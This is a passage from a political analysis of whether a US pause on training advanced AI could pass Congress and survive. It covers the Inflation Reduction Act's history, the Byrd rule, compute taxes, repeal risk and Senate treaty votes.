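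### From the 2020 primaries to the final vote

Democrats first competed with one another over climate policy. Jay Inslee, the governor of Washington State, ran for the 2020 presidential nomination almost entirely on climate. He polled at around 1 percent and dropped out in August 2019, but Elizabeth Warren adopted much of his plan, and Joe Biden expanded his own climate plan after beating Bernie Sanders. *How Senate Dems broke decadeslong climate losing streak* (Sobczyk and Dillon, 2022) describes 2020 as the first election in which a presidential candidate made climate a top issue.

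In January 2021, Democrats won two runoff elections in Georgia. That gave them 50 Senate seats and, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking ties, control of both Congress and the White House. They stopped looking for Republican votes on climate and put climate policy in a reconciliation bill with most of the rest of their program. Progressives wanted to spend $6 trillion, but the figure was down to $3.5 trillion when serious talks began. The House passed a smaller version, the Build Back Better Act, that November. In December, Joe Manchin of West Virginia said he would vote against it, which was enough to defeat it.

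The bill nearly failed again the following summer. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, threatened to block a bipartisan bill subsidizing semiconductor factories unless Democrats gave up on their climate bill. Days later, Manchin said he was worried about inflation and left the negotiations. On 27 July 2022, the Senate passed the semiconductor bill shortly after noon, and about four hours later Manchin and Chuck Schumer announced a climate deal. The Intercept (2022) wondered whether Manchin had staged the walkout. Green (2022), in *How did the Democrats’ major spending bill get off life support?*, credits secret talks with reviving the bill and thinks they could easily have failed.

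The Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act on 7 August by 51 to 50, with Harris casting the deciding vote, and the House followed on 12 August by 220 to 207. Biden signed it four days later, almost 19 months after taking office.

### What one senator could demand

Because Democrats had no votes to spare, any of their senators could have stopped the bill. Manchin, who came from a coal state and chaired the energy committee, used this power to get mandatory sales of oil and gas leases, a promise of a separate bill to speed up energy permits, and a rule tying the tax credit for electric cars to battery mineral supply chains that did not yet exist. He also got oil and gas companies roughly $1.5 billion in grants before they had to pay a new charge on leaked methane.

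Manchin's most important demand was that Democrats drop the Clean Electricity Performance Program. This $150 billion plan would have paid power companies that added clean electricity fast enough and charged those that didn't. It was the closest thing in the original proposal to a national limit on emissions. He never directly opposed the clean energy tax credits, which account for most of the emissions cuts analysts expected from the law. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who designed the credits, told reporters he had been working on them with Manchin for a decade.

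A pause would probably face a Democratic holdout like Manchin, perhaps Mark Warner of Virginia, the state with the most data centers. In July 2026 Warner published a package of proposals that included government access to the most advanced models before release and a new tax, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. With that record, he might well vote for testing and a tax but not for a halt. A larger majority would give such holdouts less power. With 56 seats and a Democratic vice president, Democrats could lose six of their senators and still pass a budget measure.

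### Why the law paid people instead of limiting them

Subsidies suited Manchin and also fit the reconciliation procedure. Sobczyk and Dillon wrote that a reconciliation bill "could not be regulatory". The reason is the *Byrd rule*, which the Senate adopted in the mid-1980s after Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, counted 122 unrelated items in one budget bill.

The Congressional Research Service report *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) sets out six tests that a provision can fail, two of which matter most for AI. A provision fails if it doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or the terms on which the government spends or collects money. It also fails if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects. Because this second test compares the two kinds of effect, a provision worth billions can fail if its effect on policy is even bigger.

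Under the rule, an individual senator can challenge a passage in the bill. The presiding officer then rules on the challenge, usually following the advice of the Senate parliamentarian. If the challenge succeeds, the Senate cuts the passage and keeps the rest of the bill. Saving the passage takes 60 votes. The Senate upheld 73 of the 83 challenges it had settled by August 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022). One challenge removed the words "Inflation Reduction Act" from the climate bill because a title has no effect on the budget, so the law doesn't officially have that name.

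Tax credits pass these tests easily because they directly reduce someone's taxes. They also let the law's cost grow after it passed. When Manchin and Schumer announced their deal, it set aside $369 billion for energy and climate, Fortune (2022) reported. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, soon put the figure at $391 billion, according to Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Scores IRA with $238 Billion of Deficit Reduction*. Later estimates were much higher, including those in the same group's *IRA Energy Provisions Could Cost Two-Thirds More Than Originally Estimated*, Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Budgetary Cost of Climate and energy provisions in the Inflation Reduction Act* and Reuters' *US clean energy tax subsidies to cost $825 billion over 10 years* (2025).

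| Estimate | Covers | Years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, 2022 | All energy and climate provisions | 2022–2031 | $391 billion |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2023 | All energy and climate provisions | 2023–2032 | $1,045 billion |
| Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, later update | Energy provisions | Through 2031 | $660 billion |
| Same update | Energy provisions | Through 2033 | $790 billion |
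| CBO, January 2025 | Energy tax credits only (about $270 billion in the first estimate) | 2025–2035 | $825 billion |

Some of the increase comes from counting later years, when more people would be claiming the credits. The rest comes mainly from higher demand, inflation, and government rules that pushed buyers toward electric cars. The main credits had no overall cap, so the first figure was only a forecast of how many people would claim them, and Bistline et al. (2023) warned early on that nobody knew. Democrats had bargained over $369 billion and ended up with a law that might spend twice as much. (The higher cost also gave Republicans more to save when they repealed much of it in 2025.)

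A pause can't grow like this. If Congress set a weak limit to win over a reluctant senator, the limit would weaken further over time, because better methods let companies build more capable systems with the same computing power. An agency with authority to tighten the limit could prevent that, but creating one is regulation, so the Byrd rule would again be an obstacle.

### A training ban and a computing tax

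A ban on training powerful models would almost certainly fail the Byrd rule. Fines for violators would bring in some revenue, but that wouldn't be the ban's purpose. Provisions with much larger budget effects have failed. In 2021, Sanders tried to add a $15 minimum wage to a reconciliation bill. The Senate kept it out, even though CBO had estimated that a nearly identical measure would add $76.9 billion to deficits over ten years. The same year, the parliamentarian advised against including legal status for some undocumented immigrants, calling it a "tremendous and enduring policy change", according to Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*.

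The most useful precedent for a tax comes from Republicans. In 2015, they tried to use reconciliation to repeal the part of Obama's health law that required most Americans to have insurance or pay a tax penalty. The parliamentarian said they couldn't repeal the requirement, because its purpose was to change people's behavior and the savings were small by comparison. But they could cut the penalty to zero, which had much the same effect for most people. By analogy, Democrats couldn't use reconciliation to ban large training runs but might be able to tax them. The methane charge in the Inflation Reduction Act also shows that a fee meant partly to discourage something can pass through reconciliation.

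The problem arises when the tax is high enough to work as a pause. Suppose AI companies plan ten training runs above the limit next year, each using $5 billion of computing power. A 10 percent tax might stop none of them and raise $5 billion. At 100 percent, perhaps four runs would go ahead, and the tax would raise $20 billion. At 1,000 percent, the companies would cancel all ten runs and the government would collect nothing. Only the 1,000 percent tax would cause a pause, and it would leave no revenue to show the parliamentarian. Any revenue in the official estimate would have to come from training runs that the tax is not expected to stop.

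Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, make the same point about AI taxes in general: a tax won't both slow AI a lot and raise a lot of money. They add that a tax on computing power would raise less as training became more efficient. A moderate tax could still slow development, which many Americans tell pollsters they want. But the richest companies would be the ones to keep going, and they are the most likely to build the most dangerous systems.

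Democrats' existing tax proposals aren't meant to slow AI much. Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which would write any such tax. In August, the committee's Democratic staff suggested taxing data centers' receipts at a "low single-digit rate" in *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), and promised that the tax would not end data center construction. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity, and Greg Casar proposed a tax on the units of text and other data that AI models process, with a rate linked to unemployment, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The revenue from all three taxes would go to people or places that AI might harm.

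Republicans found another way around the Byrd rule in 2025, when they tried to stop states from regulating AI. Weil thought the House version, a flat ban on enforcing state laws, clearly broke the rule. Inside Global Tech (2025) reported that the Senate version instead made compliance a condition of receiving federal broadband money, and that the parliamentarian cleared it. According to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), she then reopened her review and accepted the condition only for the $500 million in new money, not for the program's existing $42 billion.

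Democrats could copy this by offering federal money or tax breaks only to companies that stayed below a training limit. The offer might get past the parliamentarian, but companies could turn it down. Wyden's staff expected the largest technology companies to spend about $700 billion on data centers in 2026, nearly twice what CBO first expected the climate provisions to cost over a decade. Taking away a valuable tax break would hurt companies more, but perhaps not enough to keep them below the limit.

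The size of those investments also shows how differently the two causes divide winners from losers. The 2022 law gave a wind developer in Texas or a battery factory owner in Georgia a reason to like it, and its sponsors could win over a coal-state senator by adding money for oil and gas. A pause would take away something that companies and their shareholders expect to be extremely valuable. Congress could soften the loss by funding safety research or compensating construction workers who lost their jobs. Compensating the companies for their expected losses would cost far more than the climate law.

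### What Democrats could pass in 2027 and 2028

Democrats will have 56 Senate seats from January, their largest majority since 2009, but they won't hold the presidency. An ordinary pause bill would need at least four Republican senators to end debate. If Trump vetoed it, Democrats would be 11 votes short of an override in the Senate. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought they might reach 261 seats in the House. Even then, they would need 29 House Republicans to override a veto.

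Senators can't filibuster a reconciliation bill, but the president can still veto it. Presidents had vetoed four such bills by 2022, most recently in January 2016, when Obama vetoed one that Republicans had rewritten to satisfy the Senate parliamentarian. So a computing tax that survived every challenge under the Byrd rule would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

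Abolishing the filibuster has the same limitation. It would take 51 votes, because Vice President JD Vance would side with Republicans in a tie, so Democrats could lose only five of their own. Four members of the caucus, including Warner, have said they oppose it, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). Schumer, who beat Chris Van Hollen on 1 December to remain the party's Senate leader, has refused to commit himself. In *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, Mesa (2026) expects no real fight over the rule before the 2028 election, because the veto leaves Democrats little to gain from one.

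A smaller change, proposed by Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, could matter more. It would let bipartisan bills pass the Senate by simple majority while keeping the 60-vote requirement for others. The plan needs 67 votes, so it is unlikely to pass. If it did, it would help causes with sponsors in both parties, but not a pause that only Democrats backed.

Despite this arithmetic, Hashim is optimistic about AI legislation. He thinks four Republican senators will be easy to find after such a heavy defeat, and that Trump, who hates losing, might sign a strong bill, especially if AI companies soften their opposition. A bill requiring testing, or even government approval of the most powerful models, could pass this way. But it would pass because Republicans had joined in, which would be an argument against making AI one party's cause.

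### What one party can do without the president

Must-pass bills, such as those that fund the government, give Democrats some leverage. Spending bills often forbid agencies to use money for a particular purpose, so Democrats could try to stop the government from buying models trained above a certain limit or helping to build data centers for them. Such a provision wouldn't bind a private company that sold to other customers. The annual defense bill can include rules that do bind companies, but it also needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

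Democrats could refuse to pass a spending bill that doesn't include a pause, but that tactic has a poor record. Republicans shut down the government in 2013 to stop Obama's health law, Trump in 2018 to get money for a border wall, and Senate Democrats in 2025 to extend health insurance subsidies. Each time, the side making the demand gave in without getting most of what it wanted. Few voters chose a candidate because of AI in November, so Democratic leaders would have little reason to expect a better result with a pause.

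Democrats can do much more with investigations, which need neither Republican votes nor the president's signature. Controlling the committees lets them issue subpoenas, as Bracy (2026) noted in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. In October, Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI had acted in ways developers didn't intend. Reuters reported the request and Casar's demand that AI executives testify under oath. From January, Democrats can compel answers and demand the kind of internal documents that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release. The Senate majority can also reject nominees, as Franzen (2026) pointed out in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, and could hold up appointments until the administration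 strengthened federal testing of AI.

Democrats could also use the two years to prepare for 2029. Wyden's tax credits were ready when his party had the votes, and he had spent years getting the Democrat who was hardest to win over used to them. A committee could draft a pause bill, hold hearings on its threshold, ask CBO how much a computing tax would raise, and find out which Democrats would refuse to vote for the bill. Even with that preparation, if a Democrat won in 2028 with majorities in both chambers and a pause took as long as the climate law did, it would reach the president's desk in August 2030.

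## Whether a one-party pause would survive a change of power

A pause that a Democratic president signed in August 2030 would be fairly safe until January 2033, because the president could veto a repeal. Its future would then depend on the 2032 election. Every new president since Bill Clinton has started with his party controlling both chambers, sometimes only narrowly, so a Republican who won the White House would probably have a Republican Congress too.

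Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and Republicans repealed much of the Inflation Reduction Act less than three years after Biden signed it. The Affordable Care Act also passed without Republican votes, but it has survived two periods of unified Republican government.

### Laws that create their own defenders

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows several ambitious reforms after Congress passed them, including airline deregulation and the 1986 tax reform, to see which lasted. In his account, lasting reforms break up the old network of agencies and lobbies and give companies and voters a stake in the new arrangement. Airline deregulation did this: Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, new airlines bought planes to compete, and several old ones went bankrupt. Soon hardly anyone was left to ask for the old system. The 1986 reform closed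 many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but lobbyists remained to ask for new breaks. President George H. W. Bush pushed for some himself, as Patashnik and Zelizer noted in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), although he had been vice president when the reform passed.

*Policy feedback* is the way a law creates groups and habits that later defend or attack it. In *If Biden wants his progressive policies to be popular and long-lasting*, Hacker (2021) gives the example of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. Before Medicare, no major organization represented them. AARP then gained millions of members by offering cheap insurance to supplement Medicare, and became one of the country's most powerful lobbies.

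Feedback of this kind may be getting rarer. Hacker and Pierson (2019) think polarization and inequality have made it much harder for new laws to win broad acceptance, even laws of a kind that once did. Jacobs and Mettler, in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, argue that party loyalty and distrust of government can cancel out the support a program would otherwise gain. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter*, a study based mainly on state referendums, found no evidence that policies create their own support. It concluded that the best explanation for why policies last is that people stop thinking about them. Supporters of a pause couldn't count on that, because AI companies would be reminded of the pause every time they planned a new model.

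### Whether votes from both parties protect a law

The argument against a one-party pause assumes that a law with votes from both parties would last longer. The best evidence for this comes from Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who collected 111 major repeals between 1877 and 2012 and modeled how long laws survive. According to Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020), Patashnik's review of their book, Congress is more likely to repeal a law that only one party supported, regardless of how many votes it got. A bill passed by 40 Democratic and 20 Republican senators should therefore last longer than one passed by 60 Democrats. The risk of repeal rises for about ten years and then drops sharply.

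The risk of repeal also depends on later elections. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws is as important as looking* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) found that repeals are most likely when the majority party is united and has just regained control after a long time in the minority. When Republicans took over Congress in 1995, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity would have roughly tripled the chance of repeal. For a party that had controlled both chambers for a decade, unity made no difference. By January 2033, Republicans could have been out of power in Congress for six years. Ragusa and Birkhead also found that tax laws are among the most likely to be repealed, which would put an AI pause that relied on a tax on computing power at greater risk.

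*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) seems to contradict this. It found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones. Maltzman and Shipan later confirmed that Congress amends laws sooner if they passed under divided government.

Both results could be right, because one study counted repeals and the other counted amendments, some of which make a law stronger. Divided government is also different from a bipartisan vote. The 2022 gun law got votes from both parties while Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress. A law full of compromises may need frequent revision even if few people want to repeal it. For a pause, though, an amendment could be as bad as a repeal, since Congress could end the pause by raising the threshold a hundredfold. If Trump signed a cross-party pause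 in 2027 or 2028, it would come from divided government, and Maltzman and Shipan's results suggest that Congress would soon amend it.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) studied federal programs rather than laws. According to Patashnik's summary of their results, in an interview for Grossmann's *Can Democrats design social programs that survive*, a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of being changed or ended in each of its first ten years, including a 1 percent chance of being ended outright. Over a two-year Congress, that comes to about 9 percent and 2 percent. They also found that a program's chances of survival depend on how far the party makeup of Congress has shifted since the program began. Most of these programs had never been the target of a national campaign, so a one-party pause would probably be in more danger than the average program.

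### The climate law's Republican beneficiaries

Many people expected the Inflation Reduction Act to last because it sent so much money to Republican areas. Canary Media's *Republicans take aim at clean energy boom benefiting GOP most* reported that the vast majority of clean energy projects announced after the law passed were in Republican districts. In 2023, Legal Planet published *Why the Inflation Reduction Act Can't Be Repealed*. According to the Cato Institute, Princeton professor Jesse Jenkins called the law "very much designed for political durability" and lost a bottle of Scotch to a Cato writer by betting that Congress would repeal none of its subsidies in 2025.

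In January 2025, Mihan and Fankhauser's *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy* named 32 House Republicans who might oppose a full repeal. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* also gave the law a good chance of surviving, partly because 18 House Republicans had asked Speaker Mike Johnson in 2024 not to repeal its energy credits prematurely.

Republicans cut the credits back in the same budget bill as Trump's tax cuts. Nordhaus pointed out in *After the Green Vortex* that none of the 14 signers still in Congress opposed the bill when it first passed the House. The final version passed the Senate 51 to 50 and the House 218 to 214, with two House Republicans voting against it, pv magazine reported. The bill would have failed if two more House Republicans had voted no. Trump signed it on 4 July 2025. It ended tax credits for wind and solar projects years early but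 spared some other technologies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments*.

The subsidies hadn't had much time to create defenders. Companies had announced more than $843 billion of clean energy investments since 2022 but had spent only $321 billion, according to EHN's *Republicans push to repeal clean energy tax breaks, putting companies in limbo*. A factory that has only been announced has no workers to call their representative. The Spokesman-Review reported that E2, an environmental business group, counted about 400 projects, with 120,000 jobs, that were due to benefit from incentives the bill threatened. Meyer (2026) noted in *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed* that the voters who might have gained from the law didn't rally to it either.

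Nordhaus thinks the law's main weakness was that no Republican had voted for it. The semiconductor and infrastructure laws from the same Congress had Republican votes, and the 2025 budget bill left both largely intact and even raised the tax credit for semiconductor factories. The semiconductor law is a useful comparison because it also subsidized factories and was about as old. But Republicans had other reasons to treat it differently, since chips matter for competition with China and Trump particularly dislikes wind power.

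### An executive order and a carbon price

Biden's executive order on AI was easier to repeal than any law. Its reporting rules, which rested on the Cold War-era Defense Production Act, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, which lasted less than 15 months. Companies only had to file reports, so nobody outside the government had built a business around the order or had much to lose from its repeal.

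Biden's Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and the Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Trump's own order of June 2026 also added some oversight, so Republicans may have objected to Biden's order partly because it was Biden's. AI safety advocates still disagree about whether working through a Democratic president did lasting damage to their cause among Republicans or only gave Republicans a reason to oppose that one order.

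Australia's carbon price is a closer match for a pause because it put a cost on powerful companies. Both main parties had promised emissions trading at the 2007 election. In December 2009, the opposition Liberals voted by a margin of one to replace their leader, who supported it, with Tony Abbott, who didn't. Before the 2010 election, Julia Gillard, the Labor prime minister, said there would be no carbon tax under her government. She then needed the Greens' support to stay in office, and in 2011 Parliament passed a carbon price that Abbott's side opposed. It took effect in July 2012 at 23 Australian dollars a tonne. Abbott made a "pledge in blood" to abolish it, won the 2013 election, and repealed it in July 2014.

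Labor had tried to win over households by cutting their taxes and raising pensions to cover higher electricity prices. Abbott promised to scrap the carbon price but keep most of that compensation, which left voters with little reason to defend the carbon price. A pause passed along with money for workers could run into the same trouble, because the next Congress could keep the payments and end the pause.

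Labor returned to limits on emissions in 2023 by tightening a scheme for large polluters that Abbott's side had created. The Liberals and their allies had trouble calling the idea illegitimate because they had started it. If Republicans ever passed a weak licensing law, pause advocates might similarly tighten it later by lowering its threshold.

### How the health law survived

*Congress in Reverse*, by Ragusa and Birkhead, recounts that Republicans had promised for years to repeal the Affordable Care Act and had held more than fifty symbolic votes against it by 2017. That July, their last serious attempt failed in the Senate, 49 to 51, with three Republicans opposed.

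By then, around 20 million people had gained insurance. Many had it through Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, which also brought money to hospitals and state governments. Patashnik told Grossmann that this helped save the law, because governors, hospitals and insurers all had a stake in it. Many of the law's benefits didn't begin until 2014, which was almost too late to build this support, but Obama's reelection in 2012 gave the support time to grow.

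| Law | Signed | Time before a hostile president took office |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | March 2010 | 6 years 10 months |
| Inflation Reduction Act | August 2022 | 2 years 5 months |
| Hypothetical Democratic pause | August 2030 | 2 years 5 months, or 6 years 5 months if the president won a second term |

The parts of the Affordable Care Act that survived were mostly those that gave people benefits. Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero in 2017. It later repealed a tax on expensive health plans and abolished a board meant to hold down Medicare's costs. A pause resembles the parts Congress removed, because it stops people from doing something and gives them no money or insurance in return.

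Senate rules also protected the Affordable Care Act. Its main bill had passed with 60 votes, but Republicans had only 52 seats in 2017, so they had to use reconciliation to try to repeal it. The Byrd rule made it hard for them to change regulations that way, such as the ban on charging sick people more. A ban on training powerful models would be similarly hard to repeal through reconciliation, at least on paper, though it would be just as hard to pass that way.

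To act alone, Democrats would probably have to end the filibuster to pass a pause, or use a computing tax instead. Republicans could then repeal the pause by simple majority, or the tax through reconciliation. Even if the filibuster survived, a Republican majority might be able to set a pause's fines to zero, as it did with the insurance penalty. A hostile president could also stop enforcing the law.

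### Who would defend a pause

Patashnik told Grossmann that laws are likely to run into trouble if they spread benefits widely and impose large, immediate losses on particular groups. A pause does both. He also said it was hard to build a coalition around public health rules that prevent disease, however much good they do, because people can't see the illness they didn't get. A successful pause would have this problem in an extreme form. If nothing went wrong for three years, opponents would say the danger had been imaginary, and supporters would have no disaster to point to.

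Some people would visibly benefit from a pause. It would create a few jobs in inspection and testing. Workers in threatened occupations might credit it with saving their jobs, though companies could still replace many of them with existing AI. Some AI companies that had fallen behind might like a limit that stopped the leaders and let them catch up, but they would probably turn against it once they reached the limit.

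People who live near proposed data centers would be more useful allies. They have already shown that they turn out, and if a pause came with limits on building the largest data centers, repeal would threaten the places where they live. The limits would have to be in the same law as the pause and hard to separate from it, because Abbott repealed Australia's carbon tax while keeping the compensation that came with it.

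Support from both parties at the start would not make up for a pause's lack of defenders later. A restrictive law can last if someone powerful profits from the restriction. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, studied three laws that provoked major campaigns for repeal. One was Prohibition, a national ban on alcohol that had support in both parties. It was part of the Constitution, which is much harder to change than a statute, yet the country repealed it in 1933, less than 14 years after it took effect. Another was the Taft-Hartley Act restricting unions, which most House Democrats voted for along with the Republicans. Democratic platforms called for its full or partial repeal nine times between 1948 and 1980. It is still in force, probably because employers benefit from it every working day and would fight hard to keep it.

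Whether a pause survives also depends on how quickly companies could start again. After deregulation, airlines bought planes and planned routes on the assumption that it was permanent, which made it harder to reverse. AI companies would instead plan for a pause to end. Maltzman and Shipan observe that people who expect a law's repeal have no reason to invest in complying with it. The companies would keep most of their researchers, who could work on more efficient methods. Their data centers would continue serving customers with existing models, and much of that hardware can also train new ones.

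Suppose the computing power in those data centers doubled every year. If a new president ended the pause after three years, a company could begin a training run eight times larger than was possible when the pause began. Better methods would add to the jump. Society would have had three more years to prepare, and safety researchers might have used them well, but the next systems could arrive much more suddenly than they would have without a pause. Limits on data centers would reduce this risk because companies would still need time to build new ones after repeal.

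### How long a pause has to last

Suppose, purely for illustration, that opponents have a 0.20 chance of repealing a one-party pause in each two-year Congress, and a 0.05 chance of repealing one that both parties passed. To last ten years, a pause has to survive five Congresses. The one-party pause would do so with probability 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.33, and the cross-party pause with probability 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.77.

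A route's value is its chance of passing a pause multiplied by the chance that the pause lasts long enough. Over ten years, the chance of lasting is 33 percent for a one-party pause and 77 percent for a cross-party pause, so the two routes are equally good if the cross-party route is about 43 percent as likely as the one-party route to pass a pause.

| How long the pause must last | One-party pause survives | Cross-party pause survives | How likely the cross-party route must be to pass, relative to the one-party route |
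|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 80% | 95% | 84% |
| 4 years | 64% | 90% | 71% |
| 6 years | 51% | 86% | 60% |
| 10 years | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| 20 years | 11% | 60% | 18% |

For example, suppose Democrats have a 20 percent chance of passing a pause alone and a cross-party coalition has a 10 percent chance. If the pause has to last two years, the one-party route succeeds 16 percent of the time and the cross-party route 9.5 percent. If it has to last ten years, those chances fall to 6.6 percent and 7.7 percent. The two routes are about equally likely to succeed at eight years.

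The result depends heavily on how much Republican votes would reduce the risk of repeal. If Maltzman and Shipan's findings apply to a pause, the reduction could be small. If a cross-party pause had a repeal risk of 0.15 per Congress instead of 0.05, it would need to be 74 percent as likely to pass as a one-party pause to break even at ten years. The risk would also vary over time. Repeal of a one-party pause would be very unlikely while the president who signed it was still in office, so over two years there might be almost no difference between the routes. Most of the risk would come when a president who opposed the pause took office with a Congress that agreed.

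The calculation also omits the wait for a Democratic president, which would last until at least 2029. The one-party route would therefore come too late for anyone who expects dangerous systems before then, even if they want only a short pause.

Pause advocates want different lengths of time for different purposes. Two or three years might be enough to set up a testing agency or negotiate with China. If the pause has to last until researchers can show they can control far more capable systems, nobody knows how long it would take, and it could be decades. An expiry date might make a pause easier to enact, but opponents could then end it by blocking its renewal, which is much easier than repealing a law. Patashnik advised Democrats in 2021 to set short deadlines only for programs with strong defenders, such as dental care for older people, and to make programs with scattered beneficiaries as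 permanent as possible, or at least make them last a decade.

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced contains both a temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Democrats could reasonably gamble on passing the temporary pause without Republican votes if they thought a few years would be enough. A permanent ban would have to survive several Republican presidents, and it would be much more likely to do so if some Republicans had voted for it.

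## How partisanship affects treaty votes in the Senate

Even a lasting US pause would bind only the companies that American law can reach, so many pause proposals depend on an agreement with China and other countries, like the one Bernie Sanders wants Trump to negotiate with Xi Jinping. If the agreement were a treaty, it would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Democrats will have 56 seats in January, so with all 100 senators present, a treaty would need 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it, compared with four to end a filibuster.

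Republicans used to supply such votes easily, but they have done so much less often since the 1990s:

| Vote | Result | Democrats | Republicans | President at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1988 | 83–0 | All in favor | All in favor | Reagan (R) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, April 1997 | 74–26 | 45–0 | 29–26 | Clinton (D) |
| Byrd-Hagel resolution on climate talks, July 1997 | 95–0 | 41–0 | 54–0 | Clinton (D) |
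| Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty, 1999 | 48–51 | 44–0 | 4–51 | Clinton (D) |
| New START, on nuclear weapons, 2010 | 71–26 | 58–0 | 13–26 | Obama (D) |
| Kigali Amendment, on refrigerant gases, 2022 | 69–27 | 48–0 | 21–27 | Biden (D) |

The party counts for the chemical weapons, New START and Kigali votes come from ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*, *Senate Vote 298* and *Senate Vote 343*. The Democratic counts for 2010 and 2022 include two independents. Byrd-Hagel was a resolution, so it needed only a majority.

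No Democrat voted against any of the five treaties, though Robert Byrd of West Virginia answered "present" on the test ban. Republicans cast all the votes against them, counting Bob Smith of New Hampshire, who had briefly left the party in 1999. So whether the Senate approved a treaty has depended on how many Republicans voted with the Democrats.

### When industry wanted the treaty

Ronald Reagan sent the Montreal Protocol to the Senate on 21 December 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987), and the Senate approved it 83–0 on 14 March 1988 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*). The protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, had dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986. It expected to sell substitutes, and it preferred a treaty that also bound its foreign rivals over American rules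 that bound only American companies.

The Kigali Amendment extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced ozone-depleting chemicals but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Robert Menendez, the New Jersey Democrat who led the debate, cited support from the National Association of Manufacturers and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (Congressional Record, 2022). He said American companies led in the next generation of chemicals, while China had "doubled down on yesterday's chemicals".

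Congress had also already ordered an 85 percent cut by 2036 in a law passed in December 2020. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, backed the treaty partly because it gave regulators no new powers. If the Senate had rejected it, American companies would have lost exports and still faced the same rules. The vote came six weeks after the Inflation Reduction Act passed without a single Republican vote, which suggests that a climate measure could still win Republican support if it looked like a trade measure.

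Senators also voted 96 to 0 for an amendment declaring that China was not a developing country and should not get the easier terms of one. The amendment may have reassured some senators, but the two Republicans behind it, Mike Lee and Dan Sullivan, still voted against the treaty.

Kigali suggests that an AI treaty would be easier to win after a domestic law. If the law already limited what American companies could build, those companies would have a strong reason to lobby for a treaty that put the same limit on Chinese rivals. But the law would be difficult to pass, since its opponents would say that China was still racing ahead. AI companies also have less to gain than the chemical makers did, because a pause offers them no new product to sell in place of the one it forbids.

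The pool of willing Republicans is also shrinking. At least nine of the 21 who voted for the Kigali Amendment will have left the Senate by January 2027, including Mitch McConnell, Mitt Romney and Marco Rubio.

### Two ways to fail

In the Byrd-Hagel resolution, the Senate warned Bill Clinton not to sign a climate agreement that would seriously harm the economy, or one that limited American emissions unless developing countries also accepted limits in the same period. In an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997), the Republican politician Jack Kemp described the resolution as a non-binding measure with 65 sponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists no votes against it. That December, Clinton's negotiators still agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which set no limits for China or India. Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate.

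Polarization doesn't explain this failure. Democratic and Republican voters gave pollsters similar answers about warming that year, and every Democrat who voted supported the Byrd-Hagel resolution. John Kerry, who signed the Paris Agreement for the United States 19 years later, was one of them, so a senator could vote for the resolution without being hostile to climate policy. An AI treaty that paused American companies and let China catch up would probably lose Democratic as well as Republican votes.

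The test ban failed mostly along party lines. International Information Programs, a federal office that explained American policy to foreign readers, attributed the result to a mixture of partisanship and deeply held conviction. Many Republicans sincerely doubted that the United States could detect small secret tests, or keep its warheads reliable without testing them. Richard Lugar of Indiana, who had worked on arms control for years, voted against the test ban but supported New START in 2010.

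Partisanship showed in how the vote was scheduled. Republican leaders left the treaty untouched for two years, then scheduled a vote at less than two weeks' notice. John Warner, a Republican, and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat, collected 62 signatures on a letter asking to postpone it, but their leaders did not. The Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) quotes Joe Biden, then a senator, warning that the vote was about "ending the regime of arms control". Controlling the schedule therefore helps a treaty's supporters even when they are well short of two-thirds, and Democrats will control it in 2027 and 2028.

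### Why a dovish president pays more

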